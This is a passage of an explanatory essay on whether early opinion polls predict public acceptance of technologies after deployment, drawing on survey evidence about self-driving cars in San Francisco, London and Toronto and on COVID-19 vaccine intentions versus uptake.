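# How public moral attitudes toward a technology change after real deployment

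## What a poll taken before deployment measures

Opinion research on a new technology usually starts before it reaches the public. Pollsters ask national samples whether they would ride in a self-driving car, or want the police to scan faces in a crowd, though few respondents have seen either happen. Governments and companies then use the results to help decide whether to allow the technology, and on what terms. If most people object at this stage, how well does that predict their view five years later, once the technology is part of ordinary life?

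An early poll, taken before deployment or while very few people have met the technology, measures acceptability, which is how people judge a technology before they have experience of it. Acceptance is how they judge it, or whether they use it, once it operates around them. Schuitema, Steg and Forward (2010) made the same distinction in *Explaining differences in acceptability before and acceptance after the implementation*, when they questioned people before and after a trial of a congestion charge (a fee for driving in the busy part of a city) in Stockholm. Nobody can measure acceptance in advance, so anyone who relies on an early poll is assuming that acceptance will resemble acceptability.

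### Moral and performance objections

The reason people object to a technology matters when forecasting how their attitudes will change after deployment. Take an app that lets parents follow a teenager's phone on a map. One parent won't install it because it drains the battery and often shows the wrong street. This is a performance objection, meaning the parent thinks the app is unsafe, costly or unreliable, and a better app would remove it. Another parent won't install it because they think spying on their own child is wrong. Better performance would not remove this moral objection, and more precise tracking might even make the app worse in that parent's view.

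A plain "support or oppose" poll combines people who object to how well a technology works now with people who would object however well it worked. One way to separate them is to ask again about an imagined, better version. Simon Friis and James Riley did this for AI at work, in a study described in the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. They had 2,357 US adults rate occupations drawn from a list of 940, once with AI as it was in 2025 and once with an imagined AI that did the job better and more cheaply than a person. The share of occupations that the public would hand over to AI rose from 30% to 58%. Even with the better AI, the public would not hand over the work of clergy, childcare workers or therapists.

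The other way is to ask about principle directly. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey paper on military AI in nine countries, does this with three statements, including one that the use of lethal autonomous weapons is morally unacceptable. According to the paper, these items cannot detect opposition that depends on results, because none of them varies civilian harm, legality or how well the weapon works.

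Psychologists disagree about whether to believe people who say no evidence would change their minds about genetically modified food. Scott, Inbar and Rozin, in *Evidence for Absolute Moral Opposition to Genetically Modified Food*, found that 64% of a US sample opposed it, and that 71% of those opponents said they would prohibit it no matter the risks and benefits. *Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food "Morally Absolutist"?* disputes this finding with five studies of the same survey question. Most of the supposed absolutists either misunderstood the question or could not validly answer it. Once the researchers clarified the wording and screened out people who couldn't answer, absolutism fell to near zero, and most opponents were willing to welcome modified food in an imagined world where it was safe and useful.

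Inbar, Scott and Rozin (2025), in *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food*, have since put the question to 1,599 people in three countries. Among opponents, 81.3% in the United States, 87.4% in Germany and 93.1% in France said they would ban the food regardless of consequences. These people were also less willing to eat it and more willing to campaign against it, so the answer does seem to identify a group with stronger feelings. It does not establish that those feelings would last if people ate the food for ten years without harm. In *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, most participants did not oppose the use of AI, but most of those who did similarly said that proof of benefit would not change their minds. All of these are answers to hypothetical questions, and respondents may be wrong about how stubborn they would be.

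### Answers about an unfamiliar thing

People polled about a technology before it is deployed have to imagine it, and much of what they imagine comes from the questionnaire. This weakens their answers, whatever their reasons for them, in a way that doesn't apply to answers about familiar things like buses or dentists.

Some people also answer polls without having a view. Sturgis and Smith (2010), in *Fictitious issues revisited*, found that a significant minority of the British public would offer opinions on policy issues that did not exist. Best and McDermott, in *Measuring Opinions vs. Non-Opinions*, ran experiments on a real but poorly understood law, the USA Patriot Act, and warned that pollsters asking about such subjects may manufacture public opinion instead of measuring it. This can easily happen with new technology. *Informed and uninformed public opinions on CO2 capture and storage*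 is a Dutch study of attitudes to capturing carbon dioxide and burying it underground (CCS), which most of the Dutch public had never heard of. In the study, 327 people answered an ordinary questionnaire, while 995 others first worked through information that experts thought necessary for a considered opinion. The uninformed group tended to rate CCS anyway, and their ratings were easy to shift.

Researchers have argued about whether early polling makes sense most directly in the case of self-driving cars. In *Public discomfort at the prospect of autonomous vehicles*, Tennant, Stares and Howard (2019) question whether attitudes to a hypothetical object reveal anything about how people will respond to the real one. They point to simulator and road studies in which users adapted quickly to new technology, in ways the users probably had not foreseen. They still think researchers should ask about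 attitudes early, but much more carefully. Their reasons are economic and moral, and they cite biotechnology as an example.

One explanation for how people answer such a poll is anchoring, which means making sense of an unfamiliar thing by tying it to something they know. For a driverless car, that might be technology in general or everyday driving. Researchers who propose this explanation surveyed 11,827 drivers in 11 European countries in July 2016, and the results fit it fairly well. In every country, people who were optimistic about technology were more favourable towards driverless cars, and people who enjoyed driving were less favourable. So a good part of what the poll measured was how people already felt about technology and driving.

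Tennant and colleagues reviewed 58 earlier surveys and found no agreed name for self-driving vehicles. Some surveys asked about "driverless" cars and others about "autonomous" or "connected" ones, terms that mean different things. Some gave respondents no explanation of the technology, and one academic team showed its respondents a promotional Google video. Tennant and colleagues' briefing mentioned lane-departure warnings and presented full autonomy as a possible next step, which they concede makes the technology sound like a natural progression. They know of no way to brief people without influencing them.

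The main result was that 44% felt uncomfortable about using a driverless car and 26% felt comfortable. When the researchers asked again at the end of the questionnaire, 61% of people with an opinion both times gave the same answer, 26% gave a more positive one and 13% a more negative one. So 39% changed their answer in a single sitting, with no new information beyond the survey itself. Many of them presumably moved only a point or two on the seven-point scale, and the average rose by only 0.2 points. However, changing the order of questions made no detectable difference to attitudes towards the cars when the researchers moved a set about courtesy between drivers to much later in the survey for a random half of the British and German samples.

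*Temporal stability of public acceptability of novel and established energy technologies* (Görsch, Perlaviciute and Steg, 2025) measured how much answers drift over months when little happens to the technology. The researchers asked 205 psychology students in Groningen, in the Netherlands, to rate four technologies on seven-point scales, and asked them again about four and a half months later. The technologies were two established ones, wind and nuclear power, and two novel ones, CCS and deep geothermal energy, which draws heat from far underground.

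The mean ratings barely changed between the surveys, from 4.48 to 4.40 for CCS and from 3.79 to 3.91 for nuclear power. The mean for CCS was stable because individual moves up and down cancelled out, although the average student's rating moved by roughly a full point. The correlation between the first and second ratings was 0.79 for nuclear power and 0.28 for CCS, where 1 would mean that the students kept exactly their relative positions and 0 that the first rating did not help predict the second. The first CCS rating accounted for only about 7% of the variation in the second.

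The correlation for wind was only 0.47, surprisingly low for an established technology, because nearly everybody rated wind around 6 out of 7 and the ratings therefore varied little between people. In absolute terms, ratings of wind changed the least.

A second study, of 396 adults recruited to match the Dutch population, found the same pattern in a milder form. Over two months the correlation was 0.70 for nuclear power and 0.51 for geothermal energy. The difference in stability was small, and the researchers describe the judgements as relatively stable overall, with few supporters becoming opponents or the reverse. They expected people who knew more to hold steadier views but found no such link, either for self-rated knowledge or for scores on factual questions. People who felt more ambivalent did give less stable answers. The researchers' advice to policymakers, to help people think through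 the pros and cons before a decision, therefore rests more on theory than on their data.

No deployment took place during either study, so the figures are a useful baseline, although Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the energy crisis may have affected some answers. People's opinions on CCS only weakly predicted their own opinions four months later, with no plant built and no accident in the news, and are unlikely to predict any better across five years of actual use.

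### Two senses of "predict"

The CCS figures look like a success or a failure depending on what "predict" means. An early poll can correctly predict the share of the public that will later be in favour without correctly predicting which people will be, and vice versa.

Two hypothetical towns each have 1,000 people, of whom 400 support a new technology and 600 oppose it before it arrives. The table shows what happens to these groups afterwards.

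| | Support afterwards | Oppose afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **Rising town:** 400 early supporters | 360 | 40 |
| **Rising town:** 600 early opponents | 240 | 360 |
| **Level town:** 400 early supporters | 160 | 240 |
| **Level town:** 600 early opponents | 240 | 360 |

In the rising town, support goes from 40% to 60%, so the early poll is a poor forecast of the later level. But individuals' early answers are still a good guide to their later views. An early supporter has a 90% chance of supporting the technology later, compared with 40% for an early opponent.

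The usual measure of this for yes-or-no answers is the phi coefficient, which is simply the correlation between two such answers. To get it, multiply the two groups who kept their view, subtract the product of the two groups who switched, and divide by the square root of the four totals multiplied together:

phi = (360 × 360 − 40 × 240) / √(400 × 600 × 600 × 400) = 120,000 / 240,000 = 0.5

Even that slightly understates how well the early poll predicted later views. When support moves from 40% to 60%, some people must switch, so phi cannot reach 1. Its maximum here was 0.67, reached only if every early supporter remained a supporter.

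In the level town, 160 of the 400 early supporters and 240 of the 600 early opponents support the technology afterwards. That makes 400 people, or 40%, the same as before. Early supporters and early opponents are now equally likely to be in favour, so the top of the formula is 160 × 360 − 240 × 240 = 0, and phi is zero. A person's early answer therefore did not help predict their later one, and the early poll matched the later level of support only because 240 supporters became opponents and 240 opponents became supporters.

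A government wondering whether a policy will have majority support in five years needs to predict overall support, but a hospital or city might want to know which groups will still be unhappy and may need an alternative.

### What each kind of survey can show

In a repeated cross-section, researchers ask a new sample the same question each time. This is the most common kind of evidence on technology attitudes, and it can be collected for decades without tiring respondents. It shows only net change, so it would show the 20-point gain in the rising town but no change in the level town, where 480 people, nearly half the town, had switched sides. It also has sampling error. With 1,000 random respondents in each poll, a gap of less than about four points between two polls could easily be due to chance.

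In a panel survey, researchers question the same people more than once. Only this design can measure turnover, the share of people who change their answer in either direction, which is 28% in the rising town and 48% in the level one. But some people drop out. Fewer than half of the 467 Groningen students with usable first answers came back for the second round. If the ones who lost interest also held the least stable opinions, the remaining panel looks steadier than the public is. Asking twice can also affect the answers, since some people try to be consistent with what they said last time.

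The cheapest design is to wait until the technology is out and compare users with non-users, which takes one survey and no early poll. It is also the easiest to misread because of the selection effect, a difference between users and non-users that existed before use and helped cause it. Suppose that in the earlier example of 1,000 people, 400 of them supporters, nobody ever changes their mind. Supporters are keener to try the technology, so 300 of them become users, compared with 60 of the 600 opponents. A survey would then find that 83% of users support the technology and only 16% of non-users do. This gap could be mistaken for evidence that experience wins people over, even though nobody's opinion changed.

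*When the Drone Is in Your Backyard* (Nelsen, Guthrie and Vinsel, 2021) reports a survey of Christiansburg, Virginia, a town of about 22,000 where the company Wing had been delivering parcels by drone for a year. Of those who replied, 87% were positive about drone delivery, whereas the figure had never exceeded 51% in surveys of people without such experience. Exposure, meaning direct contact with the deployed technology as a user or a bystander, may well account for some of that gap. But the survey went to every home and drew 821 usable replies, presumably more from people who cared about the drones. Wing paid for the mailing and the incentives, though it had no other part in the work. Nobody surveyed the town before the drones arrived, so it is unknown whether residents were already keen on drone delivery.

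About 22% of residents who had seen the delivery drones mentioned noise as a drawback, compared with 10% of those who had not. Elsewhere, people had mostly worried about privacy and safety. The difference in noise complaints is harder to attribute to selection than other differences in the data, because hearing the drones probably caused the complaints, and a prior dislike of noise is unlikely to make anyone see more drones.

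Nelsen and colleagues recommend that future studies survey populations before and after exposure. Researchers would also need to run the same two surveys in a similar town without drones, because opinion can shift across a whole country over the same months.

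## Self-driving cars: wary nations, warmer cities

The drone survey in Christiansburg had no earlier poll or similar town without drones to compare with. Self-driving cars allow better comparisons. Pollsters asked about them years before most people could ride in one, and robotaxis (driverless taxis) now carry passengers in some American cities but not in most. Psychologists also began studying the morality of these cars early, but they picked a question that rarely came up again once the cars were on the road.

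### Whom the car should sacrifice

In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) asked US residents in six online surveys whom a self-driving car should kill if it cannot avoid killing somebody. They recruited participants on Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for small payments. In a typical version of the question, the car can either run over several pedestrians or swerve and kill its own passenger.

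Of the 182 people in the first survey, 76% thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. The second survey, of 451 people, varied the number of pedestrians from 1 to 100. Only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian, but approval rose with the number of lives saved. In the third survey, approval fell somewhat when people imagined a relative beside them in the car, though on average they still leaned towards the sacrifice.

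People answered differently when asked which car they would buy. In the third survey, 259 participants rated how likely they were to buy each kind on a scale from 1 to 100. The median was 50 for a car that always protected its passengers and 19 for one that would sacrifice them and their relative to save more people. Participants wanted other people to drive the self-sacrificing car, but they did not want the government to require it. In the last survey, of 393 people, the median likelihood of buying was 59 for an unregulated car and 21 for one that the law required to minimise casualties. Bonnefon and colleagues concluded that such a law might delay a safer technology and so cause more deaths than it prevented. They also warned that they had measured sentiment at the very start of a new public issue, and that it might not last.

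The Moral Machine, a website that Edmond Awad and colleagues described in the journal *Nature* in 2018, turned the same kind of question into a game. Visitors from 233 countries and territories made about 40 million choices. On average they preferred to spare people over animals, larger groups over smaller ones and the young over the old, although the preference for the young was much weaker in many Asian countries. The visitors were volunteers, disproportionately young men, so they were not a representative sample of any country.

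Julian De Freitas and colleagues argue in *From driverless dilemmas to more practical commonsense tests for automated vehicles* (2021) and an earlier paper that these dilemmas are of little use to engineers or regulators. They argue that real cars will rarely face one, and that a car that did would have to recognise that every option kills someone, with little time or control left to act on its choice. They would rather regulators tested whether a car drives with common sense in situations the standard rules do not cover. *Autonomous Vehicles an overview on system, cyber security, risks, issues* (2023) objects that participants in the six surveys had limited information about the option that saves the most lives, which may partly explain why their answers conflicted.

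Bonnefon and colleagues had anticipated the point about rarity. They wrote that with millions of cars on the road, even very unlikely events will happen, and the programming must include some rule for them. They also admitted that their scenarios left out uncertainty, whereas a real car would weigh risks rather than certain deaths.

Part of their result also depended on people buying the cars. In 2025, as Kelley Blue Book noted, no true self-driving car was on sale in the United States, and the public encountered the technology as a taxi. Robotaxi passengers don't choose how the operator programs the car, so the gap between the car people admired and the car they would buy could not appear in the market.

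### What people argued about instead

Once the cars were running, people mostly argued about traffic, safety and work. A 2026 *San Francisco Chronicle* article, carried by the trade magazine Mass Transit, describes the earlier complaints. Robotaxis had a reputation for blocking emergency vehicles and crushing small animals. They tended to park in bike lanes and added to traffic by driving around empty. Critics immobilised them by putting traffic cones on their hoods. Unions representing ride-hail drivers did much of the lobbying for tighter rules. Brad Templeton, a self-driving car consultant, thought some opposition on the left came from a general mistrust of corporations, since Alphabet owns Waymo, the largest operator, and Amazon owns its rival Zoox.

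Londoners raise similar worries before any service has begun. *Autonomous Vehicles Polling* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 1,053 Londoners for the Greater London Authority (GLA), the city's regional government. Respondents could pick up to three concerns from a list. The most common were how the vehicle would respond to unexpected situations (48%), the risk of collisions (41%) and technical failure (39%). Job losses came sixth, at 25%, while only 7% picked privacy and 6% congestion. The list didn't include whom the car would sacrifice, so the poll can't show how many people worry about that. It did include "other", which 1% chose.

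Politicians have focused on the same issues. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) discusses the criteria for allowing driverless services under headings such as road danger, congestion, accessibility, passenger safety and emergency services, and has a separate chapter on the taxi trade.

Most of these are performance objections, which better cars could remove. Job losses are different, because a better robotaxi takes more work from drivers. In the petition *Sadiq Khan, Say NO to driverless cars* (2026), the drivers' union IWGB asks London's mayor to stop the rollout, mainly on the grounds that technology companies will profit while drivers lose their living. The union also raises safety and congestion, but its complaint about who gains and who loses is the closest thing to a moral objection in the public argument about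 these cars. The dilemma surveys did not ask about it.

### San Francisco after the cars arrived

The best evidence of a change in acceptance comes from two polls for GrowSF, a San Francisco advocacy group that supports the cars. GrowSF's *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025) reports that in September 2023, 44% of voters supported allowing driverless vehicles to carry passengers on the city's roads and 51% opposed it. In July 2025, 67% supported it and 29% opposed it. The second poll surveyed 802 voters by phone and online, with a margin of error of 3.5 points. The 23-point rise in support is too large for sampling error to explain.

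The first of these polls was taken in September 2023, when driverless cars were already a familiar sight in San Francisco. A month earlier, California's regulators had allowed both Waymo and Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, to charge for rides at any hour. The 44% therefore measures acceptance at a time of public irritation, not acceptability. It doesn't show what San Franciscans would have said in 2015. They might have been keener before the cars started blocking streets, in which case the later rise is partly a recovery.

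GrowSF credits the cars' performance and suggests that it won over the most vocal critics. Strong opposition fell from 35% to 16% in under two years. The pollsters questioned a fresh sample each time, so the polls can't show how many individuals changed their minds. But people moving in and out of the city could hardly explain such a large shift in that time, so a good number of opponents probably changed their minds. The supporters' own reasons fit GrowSF's account. Of the 539 supporters asked why they were in favor, 30% said the cars were safer than human drivers, 18% that the service was dependable or efficient, and 16% that it was safer than ride-hailing. These reasons concern the service itself, although supporters may be repeating what the companies advertise.

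In 2026, the *Chronicle* asked 1,077 registered voters for their overall reaction to self-driving cars, with room for mixed feelings. It found that 42% called them a good thing and 18% reacted negatively. The gap between this 42% and GrowSF's 67% probably doesn't show a collapse in support, because GrowSF offered no middle answer. To compare the polls, the table combines "somewhat support" and "somewhat oppose" into a middle group.

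| | GrowSF, September 2023 | GrowSF, July 2025 | *Chronicle*, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly support, or "a good thing" | 19% | 38% | 42% |
| Somewhat support or oppose, or mixed feelings | 41% | 42% | 39% |
| Strongly oppose, or negative | 35% | 16% | 18% |
| Unsure | 6% | 4% | 2% |

Matching the answers this way takes some guesswork, since a person who "somewhat supports" the cars might well call them a good thing. But the last two columns are close enough to suggest that opinion held steady between 2025 and 2026. The middle group was also about the same size in 2023, when most people with strong feelings opposed the cars.

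Views in the *Chronicle* poll differed widely by political outlook. Among self-described progressives, 25% were positive, 30% negative and 43% conflicted, while 54% of moderates were positive and 10% negative. Jeffrey Tumlin, the city's former transport chief, described himself as conflicted. He doubts the companies' safety reports and thinks any extra traffic creates conditions for more crashes.

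### The rest of the country

National opinion has moved much less. The American Automobile Association (AAA), a motoring organisation, has regularly asked Americans whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car. Gajanan (2017) reported in *Majority of Americans Fear Riding in Self-Driving Cars, Poll Finds* that 78% would be, the same as the year before. The figure fell to 63% later in 2017. According to Insurance Journal, it then rose to 73% in the spring of 2018, after a test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and was 71% in 2019. Puma reported in *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* that six in ten drivers were afraid in January 2025.

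Fear of self-driving cars fell from 78% to about 60% over nine years, but not steadily. The lowest reading before 2020 came at the end of 2017, when hardly anyone had ridden in a driverless car, and Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars* describes another major jump in fear in a later year. The share of drivers who said they would trust such a car was 15% in 2022, 9% in 2024 and 13% in 2025. The 2025 survey had only 888 respondents, so the rise from 2024 is not much bigger than sampling error.

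Comparing polls that ask different questions can create a false trend. RTInsights' *Is American Consumer Support For Self-Driving Cars Dying?* compared four American polls from 2017 and 2018, in which the share willing to ride in a self-driving car went from 44% to 25%, then 27%, then 21%. Each poll came from a different organisation that worded the question its own way, and most of the apparent drop came before the fatal crash in Arizona.

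James's *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest* compares Gallup polls from 2018 and October 2025 that used the same wording. The share of Americans expecting driverless cars to be common within five years rose from 19% to 31%, but the share who would own or lease one was 19% both times. People also became more doubtful about safety. The share who thought roads would be safest with all or mostly human drivers rose from 47% to 58%, while the share preferring all or mostly driverless cars fell from 28% to 19%.

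A third organisation, the Pew Research Center, surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026. In *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*, Bishop (2026) reports that 71% would be uncomfortable riding in one, including 43% who would be "not at all" comfortable, while 7% would be extremely or very comfortable.

National opinion has barely changed partly because so few people have ridden in a driverless car. The title of Pew's article puts the share at 5%. Even if riding had turned every one of those people from uncomfortable to comfortable, the national figure would have moved by only five points. Waymo began offering rides to a few hundred customers near Phoenix in December 2018, but more than seven years later, nineteen in twenty poll respondents had still never ridden in a driverless car. For them, the poll measures acceptability, meaning opinion formed before use, informed partly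 by videos and the news.

People who live near self-driving cars seem to view them more favorably. Kothari's *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis* describes a survey of more than 3,000 consumers in which 52% of those in Waymo's service areas thought robotaxis should be legal, compared with 34% elsewhere. Among parents, 30% inside those areas would let their children ride in one, compared with 12% outside. Few people choose a home because of robotaxis, so selection effects are less of a concern here than in a comparison of riders and non-riders. However, Waymo chooses its cities and may well have started in places that were already friendlier to the cars.

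### Crashes and breakdowns

In March 2018 an Uber test car with a safety driver on board struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. AAA's survey, published nine weeks later, found that fear had risen ten points from 63% just before the crash. The figure had been 78% about a year before that, so the 63% may have been unusually low, and some of the rise may only have been a return to normal. Fear had not fallen back a year later.

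Uber had been testing self-driving cars in Pittsburgh since 2016, and BikePGH, a local cycling group, surveyed residents in 2017, before the crash. Its *AV Survey Results 2019* (2019) compares those responses with a repeat survey in 2019. About 60% of respondents to the second survey said that Herzberg's death had not changed their opinion about sharing the road with self-driving cars, 37% said it had worsened their opinion, and nearly 3% said it had improved it.

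Comparing the two surveys gives a milder picture. Respondents in 2019 felt slightly safer around the cars than those in 2017 had, and they still felt safer with them than with human drivers. Approval of Pittsburgh as a testing ground held at about 70%, while the share who had cycled near a self-driving car rose from 35% to 53%. Perhaps the crash harmed opinion and growing familiarity made up for it, or perhaps people who say an event changed their mind are partly just expressing disapproval of the event. Many of the written comments support a third explanation, that people blamed Uber. Respondents were angry about the footage it released and its attempts to shift responsibility, and several said their view of the technology had not changed.

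Both surveys relied on volunteers. According to BikePGH's *Autonomous Vehicle Survey of Bicyclists and Pedestrians in Pittsburgh*, 321 of the 1,119 people in the first survey were donors who answered an email to 2,900 members, and the rest found it through the group's website, social media or the news. Nearly half of the 795 people in the second said they were members. Cyclists who volunteer for such a survey know and care more than most people about how cars behave around them, and the two groups of volunteers may have differed from each other. The results show something about how engaged road users reacted to the crash, but little about Pittsburgh as a whole.

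San Francisco had its own serious crash between GrowSF's two polls. On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits later that month and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

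Support in the city was 23 points higher by the following summer. The crash may still have reduced support at first, but nobody polled the city with the same question in the weeks after it. The crash also changed what people were judging. Voters had two large fleets in mind in 2023 but mostly Waymo in 2025, after regulators had removed the operator with the worst record. That removal may explain some of the gain in support.

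Later incidents were less serious but widely seen. During power cuts in December 2025, hundreds of Waymo cars stopped in San Francisco's intersections because they could not handle the loss of traffic lights. In 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles after one drove onto a flooded lane in San Antonio and the water swept it into a creek. In the *Chronicle* poll, which came after the power cuts, respondents still favoured the cars by more than two to one. It is unclear how much higher support might have been without the stoppages.

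In each of these incidents, the car or its operator failed to understand an unusual situation, such as a person under the vehicle or a flooded road. De Freitas and colleagues wanted regulators to test for this kind of failure, and Londoners ranked it as their top concern. None of the incidents involved a choice between victims, so an early poll that asked people what might go wrong would have been more useful here than one about moral dilemmas.

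### Riders and non-riders

In the Pew survey, 40% of people who had ridden in a driverless car were extremely or very comfortable with the idea, compared with 5% of people who had not. Batur and Pendyala's *America meets the self-driving car* reports a similar gap in the Transportation Heartbeat of America survey of 8,567 adults, conducted in February and March 2026. About 72% of riders would feel comfortable riding alone in a driverless car, compared with 21% of non-riders. These percentages are higher than Pew's partly because they include people who were only somewhat comfortable.

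Batur and Pendyala call experience the strongest predictor of comfort, but riders differ from non-riders in other ways. In their survey, 18.1% of people with graduate degrees had ridden, compared with 3.1% of people with some college education. Adults aged 25 to 44 were more than ten times as likely to have ridden as those over 65, and men were more than twice as likely as women. Younger, better-educated and male respondents were also more comfortable, so some of the gap in comfort between riders and non-riders must have existed before anyone took a ride.

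To explain the whole gap, selection would have to make comfortable people about seven or eight times as likely as others to take a ride. In a group of 1,000 adults matching the survey, 247 are comfortable and 753 are not. Seventy have ridden, and 72% of those riders, or about 50, are comfortable, which leaves 20 who are not. If no ride changed anyone's opinion, 50 of the 247 comfortable people (20%) chose to ride, compared with 20 of the 753 others (2.7%). That is a large difference, but age alone produces a larger one in the same survey. Selection could therefore account for the whole gap, though it would be odd if riding had no effect.

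Who counts as a rider is also somewhat unclear. Pew found in February 2026 that 5% of respondents had ridden in a self-driving car, and Batur and Pendyala found 7% at about the same time, but Gallup had found 10% a few months earlier. Some respondents may have been thinking of a friend's car with automatic steering.

An experiment avoids the selection problem by recruiting people who have never ridden in a driverless car and questioning them before and after a ride. Wang, Hu and colleagues did this in Guangzhou, China, in late 2023 for *An Exploration of Users’ Trust in and Willingness to Pay*, and describe theirs as the first such study to use driverless taxis in commercial service on public roads. Thirty first-time riders took a 40-minute trip of about 15 kilometres. They answered questions about trust, such as whether they felt safe, on a scale from 1 to 7.

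Average trust rose by 0.74 points after the ride, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.34 to 1.13. This is much more than the drift Görsch and colleagues saw when they asked Dutch students about energy technologies twice, with nothing happening in between. The ride raised men's willingness to pay by 0.69 points but had no clear effect among women, of whom there were only ten.

The experiment makes it likely that a good first ride improves opinion, at least for a while, but the evidence has limits. The participants were between 18 and 36 years old and had agreed to get into a driverless car, which excludes the people who most dislike the idea. Two experimenters sat in the car with them. Every ride went smoothly, and the researchers say they do not know how a failure on the road would have affected opinion. No comparison group answered the questions twice without a ride, and participants gave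 their second answers straight after riding.

The change in San Francisco is perhaps the best argument against a pure selection effect. GrowSF polled voters whether or not they used the cars, so enthusiasts choosing to ride cannot explain the 23-point rise. A change in national mood can't easily explain it either, since Gallup found no similar national shift between 2018 and 2025. The most plausible causes are local exposure, including walking past the cars every day, and the disappearance of Cruise.

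Three in four Americans in Batur and Pendyala's survey wanted communities to have a say in how AI is used in transport, and as many wanted to be able to take manual control if something went wrong. People who had ridden in a driverless car were just as likely to want these things as people who had not. But riders were about three times as likely as non-riders to trust AI-powered transport, to support public investment in it and to say they would cross the street in front of a driverless car. People can apparently come to like the service and still want the same controls on it. If so, an early poll may be a better guide to the conditions people will want than to how many will be in favour.

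### London and Toronto

Both cities have only early polls so far. In the GLA's survey of June 2026, 29% of Londoners supported robotaxis in the city and 42% opposed them, with the rest neutral or unsure. The latest poll there, YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?*, from November 2026, found most felt uncomfortable with the cars but tended to believe they would one day be as safe as human-driven ones. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found that Britons were the most wary, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars.

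Londoners have no passenger service to judge yet. In February, Visavadia (2026) reported in *Britons avoid driverless cars despite major brands launching trials across London soon* that Waymo hoped to start carrying passengers by September. In September, Kersley (2026) attributed the delay to technical trouble and infighting at the city's transport authority and City Hall in *Why driverless taxis aren’t coming to London this year*. In October, a couple of dozen cars were on test runs with safety drivers, according to Wolmar (2026) in *London is the big test for driverless cars*.

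Toronto is a little further behind, with passenger rides due in 2028. Waymo started testing there in October 2026, and Liaison Strategies polled 1,000 residents by automated phone call in mid-November. In the poll, 64% supported tests with a human driver at the wheel, but only 36% supported paid rides without one, and 51% opposed them (Wilson, 2026, *Toronto residents weigh in on driverless Waymo vehicles in new survey*). About 45% thought driverless cars would make streets more dangerous for people walking or cycling, and 19% thought they would make them safer. Asked what should happen next, 35% wanted to continue testing with a driver and no public driverless rides, 30% wanted to try driverless rides in selected areas, 18% wanted to end testing, and 11% wanted an ongoing paid service.

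If early polls predict later support, about 29% of Londoners and 36% of Torontonians should be in favour two years after a service opens. If support instead rises by 23 points, as it did in San Francisco, it should reach 52% and 59%. The second estimate is crude, because San Francisco's starting figure came after the cars had arrived, and because the GLA offered a neutral answer, which tends to lower both support and opposition. Support near the lower figures would be strong evidence against the idea that people warm to robotaxis once they live with them. Support near the higher figures would be evidence for it, provided that pollsters also asked the same questions at the same time in cities that still had no service, perhaps Birmingham or Montreal.

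Opinion in London was already changing before any launch. Highways News' *Survey suggests fivefold increase in Londoners feeling “very safe” in driverless cars* reports that the share who would feel very safe as a passenger rose from 2% in 2020 to 10% in 2024. The share who would feel very unsafe also rose, from 23% to 26%, which the headline omits. Any comparison of 2026 with 2030 would need to allow for this kind of drift.

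In June 2026, 29% of Londoners told YouGov that they would be likely to use a robotaxi. When a Waymo and a car with a driver both cost $20 and arrived at the same time, 71% of Toronto respondents chose the car with a driver and 15% chose Waymo. When Waymo was $5 cheaper, 27% chose it, but nearly 60% still chose the driver. If those answers are accurate, a robotaxi company in Toronto would have to charge over a quarter less than a car with a driver to win over most passengers.

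## Vaccines: stated intentions and what people did

COVID-19 vaccines are a much better test than robotaxis of whether people act on their poll answers, because most people polled about robotaxis have never had the chance to ride in one. In 2020, pollsters asked people whether they would take a vaccine that did not exist yet. Within about a year, governments in richer countries had offered one to almost every adult, usually for free, and several research teams had asked the same people whether they had taken it.

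Psychologists call the difference between what people say they will do and what they do the intention-behaviour gap. Some people say they will get vaccinated and never get round to it, while others say they won't and then do. Measuring the gap requires a panel survey, because national percentages can hide the people who switched, as in the hypothetical level town.

### The national figures

The table compares what people said in autumn 2020 with what adults in the same country later did. The American figures come from *Building Vaccine Readiness for Future Pandemics* (Guidry, Laestadius and colleagues, 2025) and *Can we convince the unvaccinated to vaccinate*. The British figures come from *COVID-19 vaccination intentions and subsequent uptake* (Mendolia and Walker, 2023). The German figures come from *Overcoming COVID-19 vaccination resistance when alternative policies affect the dynamics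 of conformism* (Schmelz and Bowles, 2021) and its follow-up, *Opposition to voluntary and mandated COVID-19 vaccination as a dynamic process* (Schmelz and Bowles, 2022).

| | Autumn 2020 | Later uptake among adults |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 85% likely or very likely to take a vaccine | 97% had at least one dose by September 2021 |
| United States | 54% not hesitant | 67% had at least one dose by July 2021; 79% had the full course by May 2023 |
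| Germany | about two-thirds willing | 73% had at least one dose by late July 2021 |

In all three countries, more people took the vaccine than had said they would, but the comparison is rough. The surveys worded the question differently, and the American 54% is everyone the researchers did not class as hesitant. Both British figures come from one panel, whose members were probably more willing to be vaccinated than the public as a whole.

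The first good trial results for the vaccines came in November 2020, and British regulators approved one on 2 December. Sabat, Neumann-Böhme and colleagues (2023), in *Vaccine hesitancy comes in waves*, surveyed seven European countries about every three months. The share of people unwilling to be vaccinated peaked at 17% before the trial results, and the share who were unsure peaked at 23% in November. Both shares then fell. Many of the early refusals were presumably about how an untested product would perform, a concern the trials partly answered.

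A later poll came closer to what people did. In May 2021, 73% of Germans either agreed to have the vaccine voluntarily or had already had both doses. By late July, 73% of German adults had had at least one dose, and the pace of vaccination then dropped sharply, as the poll implied. But by May people were judging a real vaccine that their neighbours were already getting, so the poll was only partly a test of acceptability.

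### Britons who said no

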